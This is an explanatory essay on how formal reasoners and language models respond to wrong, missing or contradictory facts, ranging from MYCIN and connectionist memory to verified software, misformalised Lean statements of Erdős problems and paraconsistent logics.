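# How language models and formal reasoning systems respond to small factual errors

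## What it means for a reasoner to tolerate errors

A reasoning system tolerates errors to the extent that it still gives right answers when some of its information is wrong. Researchers usually call this robustness. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines a language model's robustness as its ability to keep giving accurate and relevant responses to unexpected or altered inputs.

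Formal reasoning systems and language models seem to differ sharply in how well they tolerate errors. A proof in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, can fail because of a single bad premise (a statement taken as given). A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, often answers correctly even when its input contains a mistake. This contrast is real, but it is old and rather loose, and how far it holds depends a good deal on what counts as an error and what counts as a failure.

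### Two kinds of reasoner

A formal reasoner, or solver, is a program that derives conclusions from premises by fixed logical rules, such as a theorem prover or a rule engine. Its conclusions are correct if the premises entail them, meaning that the conclusions are true in every situation in which the premises are true. The premises don't have to be true in the real world. From "all men are immortal" and "Socrates is a man", a solver derives that Socrates is immortal, which is correct by this standard. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) defines the task as a function that takes a set of premises and a question and returns true or false. In the paper's test problems, negating one term in the premises reverses the correct output.

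A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines it as a function from input texts to probability distributions over outputs. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, during which developers adjust the model's numerical parameters until it predicts a huge body of text well. Here, a model's prior knowledge means what it would answer from training alone. Its context is the text available to it when it answers, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output.

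That last item matters because many models now write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the answer. Each step becomes part of the context for the next. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reserves the term "reasoning LLM" for models trained to work this way, not models that do so only when prompted. A chain of thought can look like a proof without being one because, as Hoppe and colleagues point out, nothing forces the steps to follow truth-preserving rules.

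Formal reasoning systems and language models might respond differently to a mistake. In a formal system, changing a premise either leaves a derivation intact or breaks it. Changing a sentence in a language model's context shifts the probabilities of its outputs, but the most likely answer may stay the same. If a model is choosing between "yes" and "no" and the probability of "no" falls from 0.90 to 0.70, "no" is still the most likely answer. A smaller fall, from 0.55 to 0.45, makes "yes" more likely, so a gradual shift in probability can still change the answer abruptly.

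### Four kinds of flaw

Suppose a clinic has a rule that staff must not give amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and its file records that Ana is allergic to penicillin. If someone asks whether staff may give Ana amoxicillin, the answer is no. The file also contains an unrelated record that Ben had a flu vaccination in October.

| Flaw | What the file holds | What follows about Ana by logic alone |
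| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fact | The rule, and a record that Ana is not allergic | The prohibition no longer follows |
| Missing fact | The rule, and no allergy record for Ana | The prohibition no longer follows |
| Contradiction | The rule, a record that Ana is allergic and another that she is not | The prohibition follows, but so does every other statement |
| Distractor | The rule, Ana's true record and Ben's record | The prohibition follows as before |

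The entry for the contradiction reflects a property of classical logic called explosion, which means that a contradiction entails every statement. The entry for the distractor reflects monotonicity, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion that the earlier premises entailed. Monotonicity makes the formal system, by construction, more tolerant of this one flaw than a language model is. Ben's vaccination cannot change a solver's conclusion about Ana. A language model has no such guarantee, because Ben's record is part of the text from which it computes its probabilities.

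A wrong fact and a missing fact have the same logical effect in the table, but they differ for a reader who can draw on other knowledge, because only the wrong fact suggests a wrong answer. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) base their tests of document-reading models on this distinction and predict that misleading errors will do more harm than missing information.

Which fact is missing also matters. If the clinic's rule is missing from the file, a language model can probably supply it, because many medical texts mention the link between amoxicillin and penicillin allergy. If Ana's record is missing, the model can't have learned about her allergy in training, because it was never public. A solver can't reach the conclusion in either case unless someone has written down the missing statement. So a model should tolerate missing general knowledge better than missing particulars, which are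 often the reason for consulting a file.

Which answer is right also depends on the standard used. When the file wrongly clears Ana, a solver that finds no objection to amoxicillin has reasoned correctly from the file but reached a false conclusion about Ana. A language model might still answer no, perhaps because a nurse's note in the same context mentions a rash after an earlier dose of penicillin. A doctor would call that robust, but Hoppe and colleagues would score the equivalent behaviour as an error in their tests, where the reasoner must follow the stated premises even against common sense. Anyone comparing the two kinds of system therefore has to choose first whether to judge answers by their truth about the world or their faithfulness to the premises.

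### Brittle programs and graceful networks

The contrast took shape in the 1980s, and each side came from a different argument. One was a criticism of expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge, typically as rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle". His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Each MYCIN rule paired a pattern with an action, which the program carried out whenever the pattern matched its database. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about level with experts in bacterial disease. But if a physician entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient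 would most likely die of cholera long before then.

No premise in that case is false. MYCIN simply had no rule about treating the diarrhoea, and no means of detecting that the case lay outside its scope. That is what McCarthy meant by brittle: such programs were hard to extend beyond their original purpose, and they "usually don't recognize their own limitations". Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used the word in the same sense, for software that meets problems its builders did not foresee. People in that position, they argued, fall back on more and more general knowledge, and their remedy was to write a vast stock of it into a program by hand. The original complaint thus concerns missing knowledge. It is weak evidence about what a wrong or contradictory fact does. (MYCIN also attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, so it was never a purely classical reasoner.)

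The other half came from psychologists and computer scientists who modelled memory with networks of simple connected units. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, 1986) describes a small network that stores facts about the members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It contrasts this network with an index, which lists the people who have each property. An index works well with a correct description but fails if one detail is wrong, because nobody appears on all the lists.

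In the network, each person has his own unit, with excitatory links to units for his name, gang, age bracket, education, marital status and occupation. Units for mutually exclusive properties, such as "Jet" and "Shark", inhibit one another, and so do the units for different people. To search the memory, a user switches on the units for the properties in a description and lets activation spread. For example, switching on "Shark" and "in his 20s" retrieves Ken, the only person who fits both.

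A later handbook chapter, *Interactive Activation and Competition*, gives the arithmetic. The net input to a unit is the sum of the outputs of the units connected to it, each multiplied by the strength of the connection, plus any input from outside. With a steady positive input, and taking the unit's resting level as zero, its activation settles at

activation = net input / (net input + decay),

where decay is the rate at which activation drains away. In the handbook's settings a fully active property adds 0.1 to the input of a matching person, and decay is also 0.1. Leaving rivals and feedback aside, a person who matches all five details of a description settles at 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. With four matching details he settles at 0.80, with three at 0.75. One wrong detail costs very little. Competition between the units then magnifies small leads, so the best match tends to suppress the rest.

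McClelland and colleagues called this graceful degradation. The term now means that performance falls in proportion to the amount of error in the input, with no sudden collapse. Their original claim was that errors in the description "will not be fatal unless they make the probe point to the wrong memory", a condition that later accounts tend to omit.

We can check how much that condition matters using the full table of 27 gang members, which the online tutorial *Parallel and distributed processing* reprints. Art, for example, is a single Jet in his 40s with a junior-high education who works as a drug pusher. The table's categories allow nine ways to get exactly one of these details wrong. Counting how many of the five details each person matches in each case gives the following results.

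| The one wrong detail | Best match in the table | What an exact index returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shark, married or divorced | Art alone, on 4 of 5 | Nobody |
| In his 20s, high school, college or burglar | Art, level with at least one other person on 4 of 5 | Nobody |
| In his 30s | Ralph, on 5 of 5 | Ralph |
| Bookie | Clyde, on 5 of 5 | Clyde |

Counting matches only approximates running the network, which might break the ties either way. By this count, the network is safe against three of the nine errors, doubtful on four and confidently wrong on two. Every error changes one detail out of five, but the results differ because some altered descriptions closely match somebody else.

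Tolerance for errors depends on how many similar entries the memory holds. *The Interactive Activation and Competition Network* (Dennis, 1997) includes a student exercise that wrongly describes Rick, a divorced burglar, as married. The exercise uses a reduced version of the table of people. In the full table, Don and Earl match that description just as well as Rick does.

This toy network tolerates errors because its information is redundant. When several details point to the same answer, the correct ones can outweigh a wrong one. That protection is missing when an answer depends on a single detail, as it does with Ana's allergy. The network is not a model of ChatGPT, since McClelland and colleagues chose every connection by hand and called it a stepping stone to networks that spread each memory over many units.

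### Three measures of failure

The table about Art also shows that a system can fail in different ways. The exact index never finds Art, but for seven of the nine errors it returns nobody, which at least alerts the user. The network finds him more often, but when it fails, it gives no warning unless someone inspects the activation levels. Three measures distinguish these outcomes.

- **The share of answers that are wrong.** This is what most experiments report, usually as accuracy, the share that are right.
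- **The size of the error in each answer.** If a dose depends on body weight and the file overstates the weight by 10%, a proportional dose comes out 10% too high. "May Ana have amoxicillin?" has no such middle ground.
- **Whether the system signals trouble.** A silent failure is a wrong answer with no sign that anything is amiss. MYCIN's reply to a bacterium missing from its rules was "unrecognized response", which is a failure but a loud one. Its cholera advice was silent.

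These can conflict, and which matters most depends on the use. Dennis says he would rather his bank kept his exact balance than a best guess. In a clinic, leaving Ana's allergy status blank is much safer than filling in a plausible guess.

The robustness ratio is a convenient summary of how an error affects the share of wrong answers. It is the accuracy with the error divided by the accuracy without it, so a system that falls from 90% to 60% has a ratio of 0.67. Some papers, such as *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), report 1 minus this ratio, which is the loss as a fraction of clean accuracy. Other researchers, including Yang and colleagues, report the drop in percentage points. The choice of measure can change how systems rank. A weaker system that falls from 45% to 30% also has a ratio of 0.67, but it drops only 15 points, compared with 30 for the stronger system.

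The ratio can understate the damage an error does. On yes-or-no questions, guessing scores about 50%, so a perfect system that an error reduces to guessing still has a ratio of 0.5. If an alteration makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right by luck, the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio is also an average over the errors the experimenter happened to try. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* instead scores a model under deliberate attack by the worst result that any permitted attack can produce. The gang network fails on Art by that standard, because calling him a bookie is enough to retrieve Clyde.

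### Smooth averages made of sudden failures

A gentle decline in average accuracy looks like graceful degradation, and it is tempting to conclude that each answer is getting slightly worse. It need not be so. Suppose an answer depends on n facts, each fact is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and any one wrong fact spoils the answer. All n facts are then correct with probability

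(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01, about 82% of answers are sound when n is 20, and about 37% when n is 100. The percentage falls smoothly as e or n increases, although each individual answer is either unaffected or ruined. Even the most brittle solver would produce this curve if tested on many problems with randomly placed errors, and an observer who looked only at accuracy could easily mistake it for a system that degrades gracefully.

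Repeated trials on the same item help distinguish a model that sometimes fails on every item from one that always fails on some items. Von Recum and colleagues alter a model's reasoning partway through and let it finish eight times. They then apply three standards to the final answers from each altered chain: at least one right, a majority right (five or more), or all eight right. Imagine two models that each average 50%. One gets four out of eight on every item, and the other gets eight on half the items and none on the rest. Under the majority standard, the first model scores zero and the second 50%. Under the most lenient standard, the first scores 100% and the second still scores 50%.

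The formula also shows that a formal system can still give mostly reliable answers when its data contain a few errors. Here n is the number of facts that a particular answer needs, not the number the system holds. The answer about Ana needs two, the rule and her record. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the answer is sound about 98% of the time, whether the clinic has fifty patients or fifty thousand. Answers that need long derivations are at greater risk. Contradictions are an exception, because under classical logic two conflicting records about Ana are enough, in principle, to derive any conclusion about Ben.

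## What one wrong, missing or contradictory fact does to a formal proof

The clinic's file has so far held one rule, which forbids amoxicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy. A rule engine that advises staff also needs grounds for answering yes, so suppose its program holds two rules:

- If a patient is allergic to penicillin, staff must not give that patient amoxicillin.
- If a patient is not allergic to penicillin, staff may give that patient amoxicillin.

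With Ana's true record in the file, the engine matches the first rule and answers no.

### Wrong and missing facts

If a clerk wrongly records that Ana is not allergic, the engine validly derives a yes from the second rule, and following that advice could kill her. The file contains no contradiction, so no check of the file alone can find the mistake. A more powerful prover would derive the same answer, also without warning.

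A mistake in a rule can affect many more patients than a mistake in one patient's record. If someone types "peanuts" for "penicillin" in the first rule, the engine no longer forbids amoxicillin for any patient with a penicillin allergy. A 1% chance of a bad rule adds as much to the average error rate as a 1% chance of a bad record. But bad records affect the answers for roughly one patient in a hundred, while a bad rule makes all the answers that depend on it wrong at once.

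The effect of a missing fact depends on how the engine treats statements it can't derive. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is unknown if the engine can derive neither it nor its negation. If Ana has no allergy record, neither rule applies, and the engine reports that it can't derive an answer. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement the engine can't derive counts as false. The engine then treats Ana as not allergic, applies the second rule and answers yes, which is the same dangerous answer that the wrong record produced.

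Databases and the programming language Prolog generally make the closed-world assumption, while OWL, the standard web language for describing categories and their relations, makes the open-world one. Closed-world reasoning suits lists that somebody keeps complete. If a timetable shows no 9:15 train, a reader can conclude that there isn't one. It suits an allergy list poorly, because a blank may only mean that nobody asked. The usual remedy is to store "asked, no allergy" as an explicit fact and clear only patients whose records contain it.

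Closed-world reasoning is also non-monotonic, meaning that a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. When the clinic enters Ana's allergy, for example, the engine withdraws the permission it gave before.

### From one contradiction to every conclusion

Now suppose the file holds both records about Ana. Let A stand for "Ana is allergic to penicillin" and B for "Ben is allergic to penicillin". The file has no information on B, but classical logic derives it in four steps:

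1. A, from the first record.
2. Not A, from the second record.
3. A or B, from step 1, because an "or" statement is true whenever either part is.
4. B, from steps 2 and 3, because one of the two parts must be true and step 2 excludes A.

With "not B" in place of B, the same steps prove that Ben is not allergic. This is called explosion, and the proof dates back to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. Each step seems reasonable on its own, and people use step 4 whenever they rule out one of two possibilities. The definition of entailment gives the same result more directly. No situation makes both records true, so none makes both true and B false. Some logics block explosion by rejecting one of these steps.

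Whether a program draws such conclusions depends on how it searches. A simple rule engine doesn't. It treats "not allergic" as one more label to match, so both rules apply to Ana, and it derives both that staff may give her amoxicillin and that they must not. Ben is unaffected. Staff can see the problem if the program displays both answers, but not if it stops at the first match.

Many theorem provers are more vulnerable to contradictory premises because they work by refutation. To prove B, such a program adds "not B" to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it reports B as proved. Here the two records about Ana already contradict each other, so the program can combine them in a single step and report that Ben is allergic without using "not B". An old search strategy called set of support allows only steps that use "not B" or something derived from it. Since nothing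 else in the file mentions B, a program using this strategy finds no proof and avoids the false answer about Ben, even though the premises and the logic are the same.

The refutation also contains evidence of the fault. If a proof about Ben cites only two records about Ana, anyone who reads it should suspect that something is wrong, but many users see only the word "proved".

### How far "all or nothing" holds

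One bad premise breaks any derivation that uses it, but a conclusion survives as long as one of its derivations avoids that premise. Formal reasoning is often called "all or nothing", which describes a single derivation much better than a whole system.

Suppose Ana's file also contains the nurse's note about a rash after penicillin, and the engine has a rule that such a reaction counts as an allergy. If Ana's allergy record goes missing, the prohibition still follows from the note. If each record and rule has an independent 1% chance of being missing, this second derivation raises the chance that the engine can derive the prohibition from 98.0% to about 99.0%. Nearly all the remaining risk is that the prohibition rule, which both derivations need, is missing.

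Redundancy works differently against a wrong fact. If the record wrongly lists Ana as not allergic while the note implies an allergy, the file contains a contradiction. This is worse than the original error in a prover that can derive any statement from a contradiction, but better in a system that checks its premises for consistency before answering, because the check can now detect a mistake it would otherwise have missed.

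Rule sets without negation can't contradict themselves. If every fact and rule is positive, as in "Ana is allergic" or "amoxicillin is forbidden for Ana", they all hold in a situation where every statement of this kind is true, so explosion can't occur. But if the file lists Ana as both "allergic" and "cleared", the engine treats these as unrelated labels and derives both "forbidden" and "permitted". Leaving out negation prevents explosion, but it also prevents the engine from detecting the conflict.

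One wrong statement in an ontology, a formal description of the categories in a field and how they relate, can break some categories while leaving the rest usable. Suppose an ontology of medicines declares that nothing is both an antibiotic and an antiviral, and an editor mistakenly classifies penicillins as both. The class of penicillins becomes unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing can belong to it, and so does every class beneath it, including amoxicillin and ampicillin. Queries about painkillers still work as before. But if someone then enters an actual packet of amoxicillin, the whole ontology becomes inconsistent, and a classical reasoner can derive any statement from it.

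In the mid-2000s researchers built debugging tools for OWL ontologies to deal with this pattern. These tools look for a minimal set of statements that together produce the fault. Here that set contains the declaration that the two classes are disjoint and the two classifications of penicillins. The tools also separate the class where the fault starts from those that inherit it, so the editor can repair penicillins without changing amoxicillin.

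### Where verified software goes wrong

Formal verification of software is a practical test of what happens when a valid proof has a false premise. Developers prove that a program meets a specification, which describes what the program must do and what they assume about its surroundings, and a computer checks every step of the proof.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three formally verified programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, through code review and testing. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, which is hard to program correctly.

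| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shim layer, which links the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one network read returns a whole request, and failed on a partial one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A badly timed signal could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once |
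| Server protocols | 0 | None, in more than eight months of work |

Several of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In one test, a duplicated update let a user read a reply and then an outdated version of the message it answered.

The IronFleet specification did not require the server to recognise and discard duplicate requests, although the server did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers answered that they knew of the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this behaviour. Fonseca and colleagues still counted the omission as a bug, because applications generally rely on that behaviour. A checker can't settle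 this kind of disagreement, since both sides accept the proof.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, so most of the failures were visible. One exception was a fault in how Verdi recovered after a crash. If a temporary error stopped the server from opening its saved data, the server treated the data as missing and silently answered as if the earlier operations had never happened.

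Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, but the absence of protocol bugs is still impressive, because the same researchers found many such bugs in mature, unverified systems. Verification seems to have removed errors from the difficult part and left them in the assumptions, which sat in a few hundred lines of interface code. The remaining errors were also easier to look for because they were concentrated there. A toolkit that tested only the unverified parts, mostly at this interface, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

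A recent example of this pattern is SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Succinct Labs announced a project to verify its core components in October 2025. In a later technical review, Cody Gunton described strong results for certain parts, along with known limitations and some newly discovered gaps in what the verification covered.

### Proofs of the wrong theorem

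Language models now write many formal proofs, often in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that a model's errors do little harm in this setting, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. He is right about errors inside the proof, since an accepted proof is valid however many attempts failed before it. But the kernel can't catch a mistake in the statement being proved, because it has nothing to compare the statement with.

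A misformalisation is a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems, in which contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations. About 87% arose in translating a source that was correct and explicit. Of the rest, 23 came from conventions the source left unstated and 16 from errors in the source.

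One tiny slip was in a definition meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required an odd coefficient for every power of x, but a polynomial such as 3x + 5 has a coefficient of 0 for x², x³ and all higher powers, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" was automatically true. The corrected definition checks coefficients only up to the highest power that occurs in the polynomial.

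The best-known cases come from the Erdős problems, a large set of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Problem 728 asks about whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Both a and b must be larger than a fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a multiple of log n. The published wording set no upper limit on that excess, so for large n and a fraction below 1, a = b = n works trivially because both products equal n! × n!. The corrected version rules out this choice for large n by also requiring the excess to stay below a larger multiple of log n.

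The omission confused the early reports of success. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that a first AI solution settled one reading of the problem when nobody was sure which reading Erdős had intended. Further work with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, produced a formal proof on 6 January 2026, which completed the AI resolution of the problem.

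In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) told other Lean users that Aristotle had proved Problem 124. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within the hour that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement. The statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it. The proof therefore still held when the assumption was removed, just as Ana's prohibition still held after one record was lost. The statement also differed from the problem in a 1996 paper. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle, agreed that it had solved "a" version of the problem and that the 1996 version was still open.

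The definition chosen for a single word can determine whether a statement can be proved. Problem 741 depends on the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. All three are reasonable questions, and a checker can certify an answer to any of them. But as the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, a proof of an encoded or weakened version does not by itself settle the intended conjecture.

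How easily a misformalisation is noticed depends partly on whether it makes the statement too strong or too weak. If a lemma is too strong, the attempt to prove it usually fails and someone investigates. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a lemma whose conditions allowed one side of an inequality to be zero, which reduced the claim to 1 ≤ 0. The system detected and repaired the error. If a statement is too weak, the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. Open conjectures are riskier in both directions, because an easy disproof of a badly stated conjecture can be mistaken for a counterexample to the real one.

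In an audit of 100 non-open statements from *Formal Conjectures*, at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these had a slightly different meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written. Only the three that were weaker than intended, about 3% of the sample, carried a clear risk of false success.

Badly stated problems are often easy, so they could make up a much larger share of the problems an AI system solves than of the collection they come from. Suppose 5% of the statements in a collection have faults that make them easy, and a system settles 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. Then in every 1,000 statements it settles 30 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so about a quarter of its apparent successes are spurious.

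In the one group with a clear count, a person reviewed 44 conjectures and found no misformalisation. An earlier Google DeepMind system had resolved these 44, which are among the 492 conjectures about integer sequences studied in *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026). The conjectures mostly involve elementary operations on whole numbers, which leaves less room for mistakes than advanced definitions do. Adamczewski still thinks it likely that some of the 492 are misstated, and expects those to be easier to resolve.

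Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* reduce the risk by adding small test statements that a correct definition should satisfy. They also run automated provers on the collection and inspect any surprising success. This can work very well when many people have read a statement before anyone proves it. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, its formal proof used the collection's existing statement with only technical adaptations, so there was no reason to suspect that the theorem had been adjusted to suit the proof. Among its AI-proved results, *h1* (2026) lists two conjectures that the system proved only after their formal statements were corrected.

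### What a machine-checked guarantee covers

The largest recent verification effort shows how precisely developers can state what a proof depends on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

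The starting point was fuzz testing, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. A proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a guarantee that 239 such test programs, once compiled, exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The guarantee applies to a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

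Each part of that description is a premise or a limit. The guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs, functions that the test programs never call, a machine that behaves differently from the model, or wrong output that causes no crash. If the clinic used one of these libraries to read its files, the proof could rule out a crash on Ana's record but couldn't show whether the record was true.

On the other hand, the method removes some premises that earlier projects had to accept. According to OpenNET's Russian-language account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude worked on the compiled machine code, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate the result. Software converted the existing fuzz tests into specifications, which leaves fewer chances for a person to mistranscribe one. Nobody will read all of the roughly 180 million lines of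 proofs, but a sceptic most needs to examine the specifications and the model of the machine.

Some researchers hope to give similar guarantees for how AI systems behave in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes an approach with three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier shows that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

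The obvious objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model leaves out a way for harm to occur, a flawless proof will leave it out too. Probabilities don't remove the difficulty, because

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

If a verifier limits the chance of failure to one in a million assuming the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong, the overall limit is about 1%. Critics with experience of chip design add that chip engineers formally verify only small parts of a product and test the rest with randomised simulations, even though a chip is far simpler than a city or a human body.

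Proponents have a partial answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a model of every effect that bears on the specification, not a complete model of the world. Where feasible, the model should also err on the side of caution by allowing for more than will really happen. The clinic could do the same by treating every patient without an allergy record as allergic. That would protect Ana when her record is missing, but it would also deny amoxicillin to many people who could safely take it. It wouldn't protect her from a record that wrongly clears her, unless the clinic also allowed for false records and withheld the drug from still more people.

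In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one defender of the approach replied that many sciences, such as chemical physics, are already putting their fundamental models into proof assistants like Lean. Others argue that teams can verify many components separately and use each guarantee as an assumption in the next proof. Both practices would make formal verification more feasible and expose hidden assumptions, but neither shows that an assumption is true of a particular hospital or power station. A false assumption in an early proof also undermines every later guarantee that depends on it.

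## Formal systems designed to tolerate errors

In classical logic, two conflicting records about Ana are enough to prove anything about Ben. Classical logic treats every premise as true and has no way to mark one as disputed or less reliable than another. Since the 1970s, researchers have built systems that follow fixed rules just as strictly but don't have this limitation. In all the methods below, the conflict about Ana doesn't affect the answers about Ben. The methods differ in what they conclude about Ana and in their drawbacks.

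In the examples, the file has one record that Ana is allergic to penicillin, another that she is not, and a third that Ben was vaccinated against flu. It has no record of whether Ben has an allergy.

### Marking a statement as both true and false

In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed that a question-answering computer should use four truth values. *Multiple-valued Logics* describes the situation he had in mind, in which a computer collects facts from several informants who are each generally reliable but occasionally wrong. The computer can mark a statement "true", "false", both or neither. A statement can receive both marks because two informants disagree. Shapiro (1987) points out in *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* that a typing error or a change in the facts since the first entry can have the same result.

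The marks combine by simple rules. "Not A" carries "true" if A carries "false", and the reverse. "A or B" carries "true" if either part does. An inference is valid if its conclusion carries "true" whenever all its premises do. With these rules, the proof that Ben is allergic goes as follows:

1. "Ana is allergic" carries "true", from the first record.
2. "Ana is not allergic" also carries "true", from the second record.
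3. "Ana is allergic or Ben is allergic" carries "true", because its first part does.
4. "Ben is allergic" carries no mark at all, so it doesn't follow.

Step 4 normally works because "not A" rules out A. Here the step fails because A is marked both true and false, so "not A" can hold without ruling out A. Logics that block explosion, whether in this way or another, are called paraconsistent.

This is a serious loss, because classical logic also uses step 4 to apply rules. It treats "if Ana is allergic, staff must not give her amoxicillin" as equivalent to "Ana is not allergic, or staff must not give her amoxicillin". It then derives the prohibition by ruling out the first half, which the four-valued logic no longer allows. A valid inference has to work for every combination of marks, including combinations that nobody has entered, so the four-valued logic can't apply the rule even to a patient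 with a single undisputed record.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) surveys several ways to recover the lost inferences. One adds a separate "if" that does support the inference. The program then derives both that staff must not give Ana amoxicillin and that they may, so staff can at least see that the question is in dispute. Adaptive logics instead use step 4 by default and withdraw its results if one of the statements involved turns out to be contradictory. Another family of logics adds a symbol for "this statement is consistent" and allows full classical reasoning about any statement that carries it. The program could then reason normally about patients whose information is undisputed, but somebody has to decide which statements should carry the symbol.

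An alternative to tolerating contradictions is to find and delete them first. This is easy for a list of allergy records but harder for a large set of general rules, because they may be written in full first-order logic, the language of many theorem provers. A thorough search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether a set of such rules is consistent.

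### Answering only what every repair supports

Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) kept ordinary logic and left the faulty data in place, but changed what counts as an answer. Suppose the database requires each patient to have a single allergy status. A repair is a version of the database that meets this requirement and differs as little as possible from the original. *Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases* defines the consistent answers to a query as those that stay the same in every repair.

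Ana's file has two repairs, each of which deletes one of her records. Add a third patient, Carla, whose penicillin allergy nobody disputes.

| Query | If Ana's "allergic" record stays | If her "not allergic" record stays | Consistent answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who had a flu vaccination in October? | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| May staff give Ana amoxicillin? | No | Yes | None |
| Which patients are allergic to penicillin? | Ana, Carla | Carla | Carla |

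The last row can mislead. Ana is missing from the list of allergic patients, so a nurse who assumes that everyone else can safely take amoxicillin will give it to her. Each name on the list is right, but the list doesn't show the conflict. The clinic should instead ask which patients are certainly not allergic and give amoxicillin only to them. Ana is missing from that list too, so she would not be given the drug.

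The answer can also depend on the definition of "as little as possible". Suppose the file includes the nurse's note about Ana's rash, and the database treats such a reaction as incompatible with a "not allergic" record. Consistency can be restored by deleting either the "not allergic" record or both the "allergic" record and the note. *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2023) distinguishes subset repairs, which delete nothing unnecessarily, from cardinality repairs, which keep as many records as possible. Both options are subset repairs, so that definition leaves Ana's status undecided. Only the first is a cardinality repair, so she is allergic under the cardinality definition.

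Choosing the answer that most records support gives the wrong result when errors have a common source. If a clerk's mistake spreads to the pharmacy and billing systems, three false records will outnumber two true ones.

Checking every repair can also take a lot of computation. Each additional patient with two conflicting records doubles the number of repairs, so 50 such patients produce about 10¹⁵ repairs. For some queries, a program can find the consistent answers without listing the repairs, but for others no fast method is known. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* describes the repairs as the solutions of a logic program and uses an existing solver to search for them.

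### Recording what each conclusion rests on

A truth maintenance system labels each conclusion with the premises used to derive it. Shapiro describes one that he developed with João Martins. If Ana's two records are numbered 1 and 2, the rule that forbids amoxicillin 3, and the rule that permits it 4, then the prohibition rests on {1, 3} and the permission on {2, 4}. Once the system has derived that Ana both is and isn't allergic, it lists {1, 2} as an inconsistent set and blocks any later inference that would rest on both. The explosion proof about Ben needs both records, so the system blocks it.

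The labels are most useful when someone corrects the file. If the clinic phones Ana and confirms her allergy, staff delete record 2. The system then withdraws the permission, because its label includes 2, and leaves everything else in place. But the labels don't identify which record is false. Deleting either one makes the file consistent, and if the clinic deletes the wrong one, the patient is in danger. The bookkeeping can also grow quickly, since n premises have 2ⁿ possible combinations.

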